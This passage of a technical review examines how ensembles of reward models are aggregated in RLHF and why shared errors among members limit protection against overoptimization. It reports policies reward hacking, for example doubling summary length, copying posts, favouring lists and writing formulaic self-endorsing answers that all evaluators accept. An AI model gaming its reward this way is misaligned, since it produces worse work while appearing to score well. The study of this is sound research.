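This is the lowest average score an adversary could produce by shifting weight towards pessimistic members, if β times the KL divergence from equal weights is added to the score as a penalty. The result is close to the mean when β is very large, because the penalty discourages any shift, and close to the minimum when β is near zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and exactly that if the scores are normally distributed.

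The disagreement penalty therefore corresponds to λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5, which corresponds to a β of 1. Their actual KL weight was 0.01, which corresponds to a λ of 50, and at that value the full formula is almost the same as taking the minimum. Their penalty worked even though it was far milder than the theory implies it should be.

The full formula also avoids a defect of the variance penalty, which gave answer B in the earlier example a score of −8.5. With β = 1, the full formula gives B −0.8, and its result can never be lower than the lowest member's score.

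### Why this was a favourable test

Several features of Coste and colleagues' design make an ensemble likely to succeed. The researchers trained its members on the gold model's own labels. The labelled answers came from the same policy that the researchers later optimised, and the instructions were of the same kind in both stages. As in the original gold-model experiment, any bias in the gold model counted as part of true quality.

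The label noise was also unusually easy to deal with, because random reversals average out. Real labelling mistakes can depend on the content. Suppose people also mislabel 25% of comparisons, but only because they sometimes choose a longer answer over a better one. If the longer answer is worse in half of all comparisons, half the labels in that group are wrong, so they give no reason to prefer the better answer to the longer one. Every ensemble member learns from these same misleading labels.

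The sample answers show another limit of cautious aggregation, which did not prevent factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with a single reward model wrote a long answer that repeatedly called Seattle-Tacoma International Airport a major hub. The policies trained with cautious rules repeated themselves less, but the one trained with the minimum put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the disagreement penalty put it "about 70 miles east of the city". The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer, which gave the distance as 10 miles, was more accurate. Coste and colleagues measured quality only by the gold model's score, so they had no separate check on facts.

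An ensemble of five reward models also has five times as many parameters as the single model it is compared with. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits this advantage by using three smaller reward models, such as three with 410 million parameters each for a 1-billion-parameter policy.

### The rules as baselines in later work

Later researchers have mostly used these rules as baselines for their own methods. This gives them a reason to tune the new method more carefully than the old ones, but they have also tested the rules on larger models and on real human choices.

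Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies on human comparisons. Their method, EPPO, looks inside the policy. It measures how much the total size of the activations shrinks in the final layer, and penalises answers for which this loss differs from the starting model's. GPT-4 compared EPPO's answers with those of policies trained in other ways. The table shows EPPO's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so a lower number means a stronger competitor:

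| EPPO compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO with KL penalty, one reward model | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Mean of five | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Minimum of five | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Disagreement penalty, five members | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| Averaged weights of six | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

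Every ensemble did better against EPPO than plain PPO did. Both cautious rules beat the mean on three of the four tasks, and the disagreement penalty also beat it on the fourth. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that caution helps in reinforcement learning. But the best rule varied by task, and a single reward model with a tuned KL penalty beat all the ensembles on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues apparently trained the ensemble policies without a KL penalty, so the table leaves out the combination of an ensemble and a KL penalty, which had worked best in 2023. The comparison is also indirect, since two policies' results against EPPO don't determine which would win if they were compared directly.

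Some reward hacking remained under all the ensemble methods. Miao and colleagues looked for it with another reward model, whose internal representation tends to place hacked answers far from ordinary ones. Training against the ensembles produced fewer of these outlying answers than training against a single reward model, but more than EPPO did.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, returned to the gold-model set-up and used two cautious rules, the minimum and the disagreement penalty, as baselines. When an answer contained only words that were plausible continuations given the reward model's training data, the reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons. For other answers, agreement fell to 58.1%, and these answers became more common as training went on. Their method assigns the lowest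 possible value to any word the training data would not support and leaves the rest unchanged. They report that it prevented overoptimization better than the baselines. They object that the cautious rules also lower the scores of familiar answers, on which the reward model is fairly reliable.

Cautious aggregation can be less accurate than averaging on fixed comparisons, where no policy is trying to exploit the scores. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested rules for combining their scores on RewardBench. The mean chose the better answer 84.8% of the time, the disagreement penalty 84.0% and the minimum 82.4%, compared with 82.9% for a single model. The minimum's result may be partly an artefact, because the researchers appear to have combined raw scores, and any constant offsets between the models'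 scores would distort the minimum.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the ensemble's members rose when it should. When they reversed different shares of the training labels, disagreement didn't track the amount of noise. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the members can all predict that people are divided. More concerning, disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which were all unlike the training data. A disagreement penalty would therefore have given little extra protection on that unfamiliar material.

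### Nine reward models for images

Coste and colleagues' members had nearly everything in common. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, instead combined nine public reward models with different designs and training data. Their task was image inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. For each picture an inpainting model produced 16 candidates, and the researchers averaged the ranks that the nine reward models gave them. They then trained the inpainting model to prefer the candidate with the best average rank to the one with the worst. GPT-4 scored the results out of 100 on a benchmark called BrushBench:

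| Training pairs chosen by | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank of all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The experiment used two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and nine reward models, including HPSv2 and PickScore. The ensemble was not the best on either inpainting model, but it came close on both, while the best single reward model differed between them. HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images, and PickScore favours dimmer and plainer ones. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so training on HPSv2's choices made them garish. Averaging the reward models helped because these two biases are opposite.

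In later runs with tuned settings, excluding the weakest reward model raised the GPT-4 score from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill. Weighting the reward models by GPT-4's earlier verdicts also raised the scores, but this test is partly circular because GPT-4 was again the judge. Yuan and colleagues found that some reward hacking remained, and that one refined version of the ensemble amplified biases shared by many of the reward models. They didn't test taking the minimum reward or penalizing disagreement, so their results support combining varied reward models but don't show whether cautious aggregation helps.

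### Six rules on the same answers

The most direct comparison of aggregation rules is a 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab. They used five public reward models, three of them from one family, and 320 GSM8K word problems. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem. Every rule chose from the same answers, and they tested all 31 combinations of the five reward models. They set aside 120 problems for the final test and tuned the rules on other problems.

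The six rules were the best single reward model, the mean, the minimum, a disagreement penalty, weights based on the covariance of the members' errors (with no negative weights), and CARE, a published method that tries to separate quality from hidden influences on several members at once. The results for all five members and 32 answers were:

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 | Share correct, with 95% interval |
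|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 | 7.5% (3.3 to 12.5) |
| CARE | 11 | 9.2% (4.2 to 14.2) |
| Mean | 12 | 10.0% (5.0 to 15.8) |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Disagreement penalty | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Covariance weights | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |

The three rules at the bottom beat the mean by one problem. For the weighted rules, Afrin and Shihab estimate the difference at 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. The best single model scored 2.5 points lower than the mean, but the interval for that difference (−6.7 to 0.8) also includes zero. The ensemble did beat the five models' average individual score, by 2.8 points (0.3 to 5.8).

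The effect on inflated scores was much clearer. Afrin and Shihab measured how far the chosen answer's score exceeded its actual quality, after centring the scores so that lowering all of them equally would not count as an improvement. Averaging five models reduced this excess by 0.107 compared with single models (0.080 to 0.139), a large reduction, but improved the chosen answers only slightly. Of the other rules, only covariance weighting did no worse than averaging at reducing the excess.

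The weak generator limits what the audit can show about quality. Only about 3% of its answers were correct, and in the final test 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The interval for the weighted rules includes an advantage of 4.2 points over the mean, which would be large compared with the mean's 10%. Choosing from 32 answers also optimises against the reward models far less strongly than choosing from 12,500, and much less than reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules had shown their clearest advantage. With only one task and one generator, the audit can't show whether that advantage would reappear under stronger optimisation.

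## Why agreement among members cannot rule out a shared error

An aggregation rule uses only the members' scores. Lower scores from the other members can reveal that one member has overrated an answer, but if every member overrates it by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a better answer that every member rated correctly. Errors this widespread do occur. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as finished.

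### Shared and member-specific error

Member i's score for an answer has three parts:

sᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

Here q is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and uᵢ is member i's own error. If all the members overrate long answers, c is high for long answers and low for short ones. A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't count as shared error here, because it can't change which answer scores highest.

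Suppose that c and the uᵢ are independent of one another and average zero over the policy's answers, and that every uᵢ has the same variance. Each member's total error, eᵢ = c + uᵢ, then has variance σ² = Var(c) + Var(u), and the errors of any two members have correlation

ρ = Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(u)]

which is the fraction of a member's error variance that comes from the shared error.

The error of the mean score is the average of e₁ to e_k. Its variance is the sum of all the members' error variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

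variance of the mean's error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

Adding members shrinks the 1/k term towards zero, but the other term approaches ρσ², the variance of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab point out that the formula also holds when some pairs of members are more closely correlated than others, if ρ is the average correlation.

The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the formula above gives

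effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five members count as about 1.67 independent members. As the number of members grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no ensemble counts as more than two.

| Correlation | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
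| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten neighbours reveals less about a country than interviewing ten people from different parts of it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion about any set of dependent sources that estimate one quantity, and described the upper limits on precision and value as "remarkably low".

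### What disagreement measures

If s̄ is the mean score and ū is the average of the members' own errors, then

sᵢ − s̄ = uᵢ − ū

True quality and the shared error both cancel. The variance of the members' scores, which a disagreement penalty subtracts, therefore depends only on the members' own errors. On average,

disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

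Disagreement can be low where the risk is high, and high where the risk is low. The table compares two ensembles of five:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Average disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.02 |
| No shared error | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The members without a shared error disagree 50 times as much, yet their mean has only a quarter of the error variance.

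For every answer, the average of the members' squared errors exactly equals the squared error of their mean plus their disagreement. Disagreement is therefore the part of the error that averaging their scores removes. If the members are each wrong by about 2 points and their disagreement is 0.02, their mean is also wrong by about 2 points. A developer could work out the mean's error by subtraction only if they knew how wrong the members are, which requires knowing the answer's true quality.

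Near-unanimous scores can mean that the members are all correct or that they all share the same error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that when nine language models gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning if shared and member-specific errors tend to be large on the same answers. This is plausible for answers unlike anything in the training data, and may be one reason disagreement penalties have helped in experiments. But it depends on the particular models and cannot be confirmed from their scores.

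### Two explanations for the same scores

A better formula for combining the scores can't solve this problem, as a short proof by Afrin and Shihab demonstrates. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

q′ = q + h and eᵢ′ = eᵢ − h

Every score stays the same, because

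q′ + eᵢ′ = q + h + eᵢ − h = q + eᵢ = sᵢ

The mean, minimum, median and disagreement therefore stay the same too, but the error of the mean changes by h, which can be arbitrarily large. The scores fit both accounts of quality equally well.

For example, let h be +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, with both kinds equally common. In one case, people value long answers two points more than short ones, and every member has learned this correctly. In the other, people don't care about length, but every member overrates long answers by one point and underrates short ones by one point. Each answer gets the same scores in both cases. An aggregation rule uses only the scores, so it picks the same answer in both cases, even though favoring long answers is right only in the first.

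This applies to any rule, including a neural network that takes the scores as input. Collecting scores for millions more answers doesn't help. It also applies to measures of how unfamiliar an answer is, since an answer is equally unfamiliar whether its score is right or wrong.

Afrin and Shihab leave two ways to rule out a shared error, which are to measure quality from outside the ensemble or to make an assumption about how quality and errors behave. CARE, one of the rules in their audit, works without human labels by assuming a particular statistical structure for true quality and the hidden influences on the members. This can rule out alternatives such as h if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, CARE can treat a shared bias as quality, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which has happened.

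### An answer that all five members overrate

Answer A, the decent answer from the trimming example, has a true quality of 1, and the five members score it 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Suppose answer C has a true quality of −1, but the same members score it 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, a shared error of 3 points. Answer E also has a true quality of −1, and four members score it 2 while the fifth correctly scores it −1.

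| | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Highest score dropped | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.68 |

C beats A under every rule because each member scores C exactly one point higher than A. Any rule whose result rises by one point when all the scores do puts C one point ahead. Dropping more scores or using a stronger disagreement penalty doesn't change this, since the spread of scores is the same for both answers.

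One member scores E correctly, but the mean, the median and the rule that drops the highest score all still prefer E to A. The minimum rejects E, as does a disagreement penalty with λ above about 0.28. The λ of 0.5 that worked best for best-of-n in Coste and colleagues' experiments would be large enough, but the λ of 0.1 in one of their reinforcement-learning runs would not. Trimming rejects E only if it drops three of the five scores, because dropping two leaves E at 1.0 and A at 0.9.

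Taking the minimum gives the right result for E only because the one low score is correct. If E's true quality were 2, the scores would be the same, and taking the minimum would wrongly reject E. This is the identification problem again, with h = 3 for E.

Errors confined to a subgroup of judges can also make correlation misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that when such errors made majority decisions less reliable, the average correlation between all the judges' errors could fall. A lower correlation means a higher effective number of judges, so the panel would appear to have improved.

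### Rare errors with a common cause

If each of five members badly overrates 1% of answers, independently of the others, the median fails about once in 100,000 answers. Now suppose half of that 1% has a common cause, such as a style that all the members overrate. On 0.5% of answers, all five fail together. On the others, each fails independently about 0.5% of the time, which keeps its total at 1%. The chance that at least three fail is then

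0.005 + 0.995 × (about 0.0000013) ≈ 0.005001

or about once in 200 answers. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Rule | All errors independent | Half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 20 | 1 in 34 |
| Highest score dropped | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 190 |
| Median, or top two dropped | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Minimum | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |

The mean fails less often than before, because the same number of errors now falls on fewer answers. The stricter rules now perform almost equally well. Using the minimum score instead of dropping only the highest reduces failures from 1 in 190 to 1 in 200, and adding members can't bring the rate below 1 in 200.

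The correlation between any two members' errors in this example is 0.5, but this doesn't imply that all the members fail together on 0.5% of answers. Chen (2026) uses the same kind of common-cause model in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and explains that with three or more members, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail.

The correlations between pairs of members' errors do not determine how often all members err together. Suppose three members each err on half of all answers. If their errors are independent, all three err together on one answer in eight. If either one member or all three err on every answer, and the four possible patterns are equally common, all three err together on one answer in four. If either none or two err, again with four equally common patterns, all three never err together. In all three cases, any two members both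 err on a quarter of answers, every pairwise correlation is zero, and the effective number of members is three.

Chen found that 67 language models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, compared with about 2% predicted from their correlations. The effective number is therefore a useful measure of how much averaging reduces typical errors, but for a developer worried about reward hacking, it is a poor guide to how often every member is badly wrong.

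### How search finds shared errors

Best-of-n doesn't pick a typical answer, so its errors are worse than the variance of the mean's error suggests. Afrin and Shihab's limit on the average overstatement is √(2v log n). It follows from the fact that the chosen answer's error can't be greater than the largest error among the n answers. If z₁ to z_n are the errors in the combined score and θ is any positive number, then

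exp(θ × average of the largest z) ≤ average of exp(θ × largest z) ≤ n exp(θ²v/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all n errors, and the assumption about tails limits the average of each to exp(θ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives

average of the largest z ≤ (log n)/θ + θv/2

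The right-hand side is smallest at θ = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n).

For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean's error, which is σ² divided by the effective number of members. With σ = 1, the limits are:

| Ensemble | v | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
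| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

If its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of unlimited size choosing among a million answers has the same limit as a single reward model choosing among a thousand.

By the same argument, the answer that best-of-n chooses is on average worse than the truly best of the n answers by at most 2√(2v log n). Both this limit and the one on overstatement can be far above the real figures. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n with normally distributed errors. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

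A simple model shows where the overstatement comes from. Let true quality have variance 1, the shared error 0.5 and each member's own error 0.5, all normally distributed and independent. When the mean score picks the best of 1,000 answers, the chosen answer's score divides up on average as follows, with figures rounded:

| Members | Score | True quality | Shared error | Members' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
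| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0 |

A perfect reward model would reach a quality of 3.24. Going from one member to five captures most of the gain from averaging. It also raises the shared error in the chosen answer from 1.15 to 1.28, because averaging reduces the noise in the score and selection then acts more strongly on what remains, including the shared error. The members' disagreement cannot be used to detect this, because in this model they disagree no more about the chosen answer than about one picked at random.

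Quality still improves here because the errors are normal and unrelated to quality. When shared errors are rare but large, search can make the chosen answers worse. If all members greatly overrate one answer in 200, the chance that a set contains such an answer is 5% for ten answers, 39% for 100, and more than 99% for 1,000. If these answers are bad and score above the accurately rated ones, best-of-1,000 will almost always return a bad answer, even when the ensemble uses the lowest member's score.

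Cautious rules can also steer a policy towards exploiting the errors that all members share, which these rules can't detect. If the reward is the lowest score that any member gives, the policy gains little from an answer that only one member overrates, but it still gets an inflated reward for an answer that every member overrates.

To derive their limits, Afrin and Shihab assume that very large errors are rare and that errors average zero over the answers the policy proposes. They extend the limits to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as long as both assumptions hold at every step. They warn that repeated policy training can break these assumptions, because the policy moves towards answers on which the reward models are no longer well calibrated. The limits therefore apply to best-of-n with a fixed policy but give no guarantee for a long reinforcement-learning run.

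### When averaging does lead to the true reward

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues published a theorem on averaging that seems much more encouraging, because the loss from using k imperfect reward models instead of a perfect one shrinks like 1/√k.

The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. It also assumes that their scores and the true reward lie within fixed limits, and that the average score over that distribution equals the true reward for every prompt and answer.

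The proof first shows that the loss of true reward is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the score, measured on the starting policy's answers. For an average of k models, squaring the error produces k squared terms and k(k − 1) products of two different models' errors. Because the errors are independent and average zero, the products also average zero, leaving a mean squared error of σ²/k. The root-mean-square error therefore shrinks like 1/√k.

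With a shared error, each of those products contains c² and no longer averages zero. The mean squared error becomes

average of c² + Var(u)/k

which can't fall below the average of c². As k grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for q + c instead of q. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees little for a small ensemble. The constant can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute value of any score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 1, the constant can reach about 22,000. For five members with typical errors of one point, the upper bound on the gap could be in the thousands, even though no two answers can differ in true reward by more than 10 points.

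Independence is the easier assumption to satisfy, because training runs with different seeds are independent given the same comparisons and pretrained model. But their expected reward estimate depends on that data and model, and may differ from the true reward. Running more seeds brings the ensemble's average closer to this expected estimate, including any bias in it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe how a reward model can fit its data perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose people compared answers that include step-by-step reasoning only with one another, and direct answers only with one another. Adding 5 points to the score of every reasoned answer and subtracting 5 from every direct one would not change any predicted choice, so the training loss would stay the same. The comparisons therefore don't determine which kind of answer is better. If ensemble members favor different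 kinds, their disagreement will reveal this gap in the data. But if they all inherit the same tendency from one pretrained model, they may all favor the worse kind.

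## Experiments in which every member was wrong together

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared tendencies of this kind in their T5 reward models, some of which shared a pretrained model while others didn't.

The experiments covered summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from people's choices between two answers. For the third, they learned from ANLI, a collection of text pairs labelled by whether one text supports the other, and scored each summary by how well the article supported it.

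The main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble. On held-out comparisons of summaries, its accuracy was 79.5%, against 71.4% for the largest ensemble members, but on dialogue the gap was only 71.5% to 69.2%. Because a judge trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, Eisenstein and colleagues also used Google's PaLM 2 language model, which had not been trained on the comparisons, to choose between answers from the optimised policy and the original one.

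### Agreement on familiar answers, disagreement on selected ones

The reward models for each task were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries of each Reddit post, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models built from the same pretrained model gave those picks 2.63, and those built from other pretrained models gave them 2.35. Checking with models that shared a pretrained model therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as checking with the others.

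Larger reward models didn't reduce this gap. About 20% of the improvement measured by the smallest reward models disappeared when separately pretrained models did the scoring, compared with 24% for the largest. These figures only compare reward models with one another, so if all of them overrate a summary, the real overestimate is larger.

The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by drawing five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 training steps and checking whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Pairs built from different pretrained models agreed much less than pairs built from the same one.

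### The gain from separate pretraining

An ensemble needs members that disagree, and the more varied ensembles did better. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 judge scored the selected answer above one from the original policy. Each ensemble had five members of the largest size, and best-of-n chose from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

| | Summaries, finetune ensemble | Summaries, pretrain ensemble | Dialogue, finetune ensemble | Dialogue, pretrain ensemble |
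|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. Single reward models also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks in PaLM 2's ratings, but the two kinds of ensemble differed significantly only on summaries.

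Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall than the other three rules. The differences are small, though, and with pretrain ensembles of the smallest members, the minimum beat the mean on summaries, 72.7% to 72.1%. Noise may explain why the minimum usually lost. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores has more than twice the error variance of their mean. Taking the minimum helps only if it prevents enough bad choices to outweigh that extra noise, and there may be few to prevent when choosing among 64 answers.

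The published reinforcement-learning results don't include ensembles that use the minimum of the members' scores. They show overoptimization clearly when the members are small or medium-sized. The next table gives the larger T5 judge's average score for the policy's summaries after training with ensembles that use the mean. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
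|---|---|---|---|
| One medium reward model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble, medium | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, medium | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One small reward model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Finetune ensemble, small | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pretrain ensemble, small | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

Only the pretrain ensemble kept improving the policy as the KL penalty weakened when members were medium-sized, but every kind of reward eventually made the policy worse when they were small. The policy trained on a single small reward model fell to −1.78, compared with −0.97 for a policy that a KL weight of 0.5 kept close to its starting point.

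How the members were built often mattered more than the aggregation rule. On dialogue, with small members and a KL weight of 0.025, a finetune ensemble scored 0.04 when its members' rewards were averaged. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised this to 0.24, while switching to a pretrain ensemble and keeping the mean raised it to 1.22. Doing both gave 0.64, so penalizing disagreement lowered the score of the more varied pretrain ensemble.

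The larger T5 judge's scores probably understated the problem. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's win rates showed more reward hacking than those scores did. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can overestimate a policy's performance.

### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against medium-sized pretrain ensembles that averaged their members' scores, and against each member alone. They then read the optimised answers, compared them with the training data, and identified five changes that the ensemble hadn't prevented.

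| Task | Change during training | The same feature in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | People chose slightly longer summaries |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage in common with the post doubled | People slightly preferred copying |
| Dialogue | The share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists |
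| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | No human choices between summaries |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries gave numbers | No human choices between summaries |

The longer summaries are the easiest to explain. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the comparisons, and the policy took that preference far beyond anything in the data. Every member had learned from the same comparisons, so all of them could keep rewarding extra length after it stopped helping. Copying from the post probably has the same explanation.

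Lists are harder to explain, since people had chosen them no more often than other replies. The members may have learned to reward something that usually accompanies lists, or their pretrained models may already have favoured the format. Lists reached about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its members, but not under the other two. A stricter rule than the mean might therefore have limited them, although those two members wouldn't necessarily have scored lists badly, since the policies trained on them may not have discovered the format.

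In the news task, the reward models may have been right about everything they had learned to measure. A short summary without numbers makes few claims, so the article is likely to support all of them. The labels didn't cover whether a summary was informative, so they gave the five models no reason to disagree about it. Ensembles helped little on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference.

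Eisenstein and colleagues relate these failures to a known weakness of ensembles. Disagreement among the members is a fairly good measure of uncertainty for cases that resemble the training data, but it is often too low for cases far from the data. A policy can move into a region where all the reward models extend the same trend.

### Why the two 2023 studies differ

Coste and colleagues got a more favourable result the same year, even though they optimised more strongly in best-of-n. They drew up to 12,500 answers, compared with at most 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues.

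The most important difference between the two studies is where the labels came from. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so its biases counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels, then evaluated the results with a judge that hadn't learned from those labels and with direct measurements such as length.

The training answers also differed. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, a separate model with 52 billion parameters wrote them, rather than the policy, so the reward models had to score answers less like their training data from the start.

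The studies also differed in how they measured reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight until it had roughly stopped improving. Coste and colleagues followed the scores during a run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have gained all the reward available at that distance from its starting point.

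Coste and colleagues tested only finetune ensembles, the weaker kind in the other study. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported poor results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suggested that the members' shared pretrained model might be a reason.

### A panel from four model families

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) used evaluators that differed from one another far more than five versions of T5 do. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to solve GSM8K word problems without seeing the correct answers. When the model judged its own solutions and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes", accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on the correct answers.

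When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and three fixed models from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

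Averaging log-probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is −1.16. If all four give it 0.5, the average is −0.69, so one strong objection can outweigh three confident approvals. The collapse is therefore hard to blame on a single bad evaluator. However, the result comes from one set of word problems and one panel, and the researchers didn't try taking the minimum.

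### How training data create a shared bias

Reward models from different families can acquire the same bias from the same comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. The paper looked at five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

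To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result back into a plain version. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, its general style couldn't explain a difference in score. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

On average across the features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

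Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Every reward model trained on the collection has the same opportunity to learn a shortcut from these imbalances, but the imbalances don't predict the size of the error. List formatting had the larger imbalance, yet the reward models' preferences differed from people's on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people often liked lists too.

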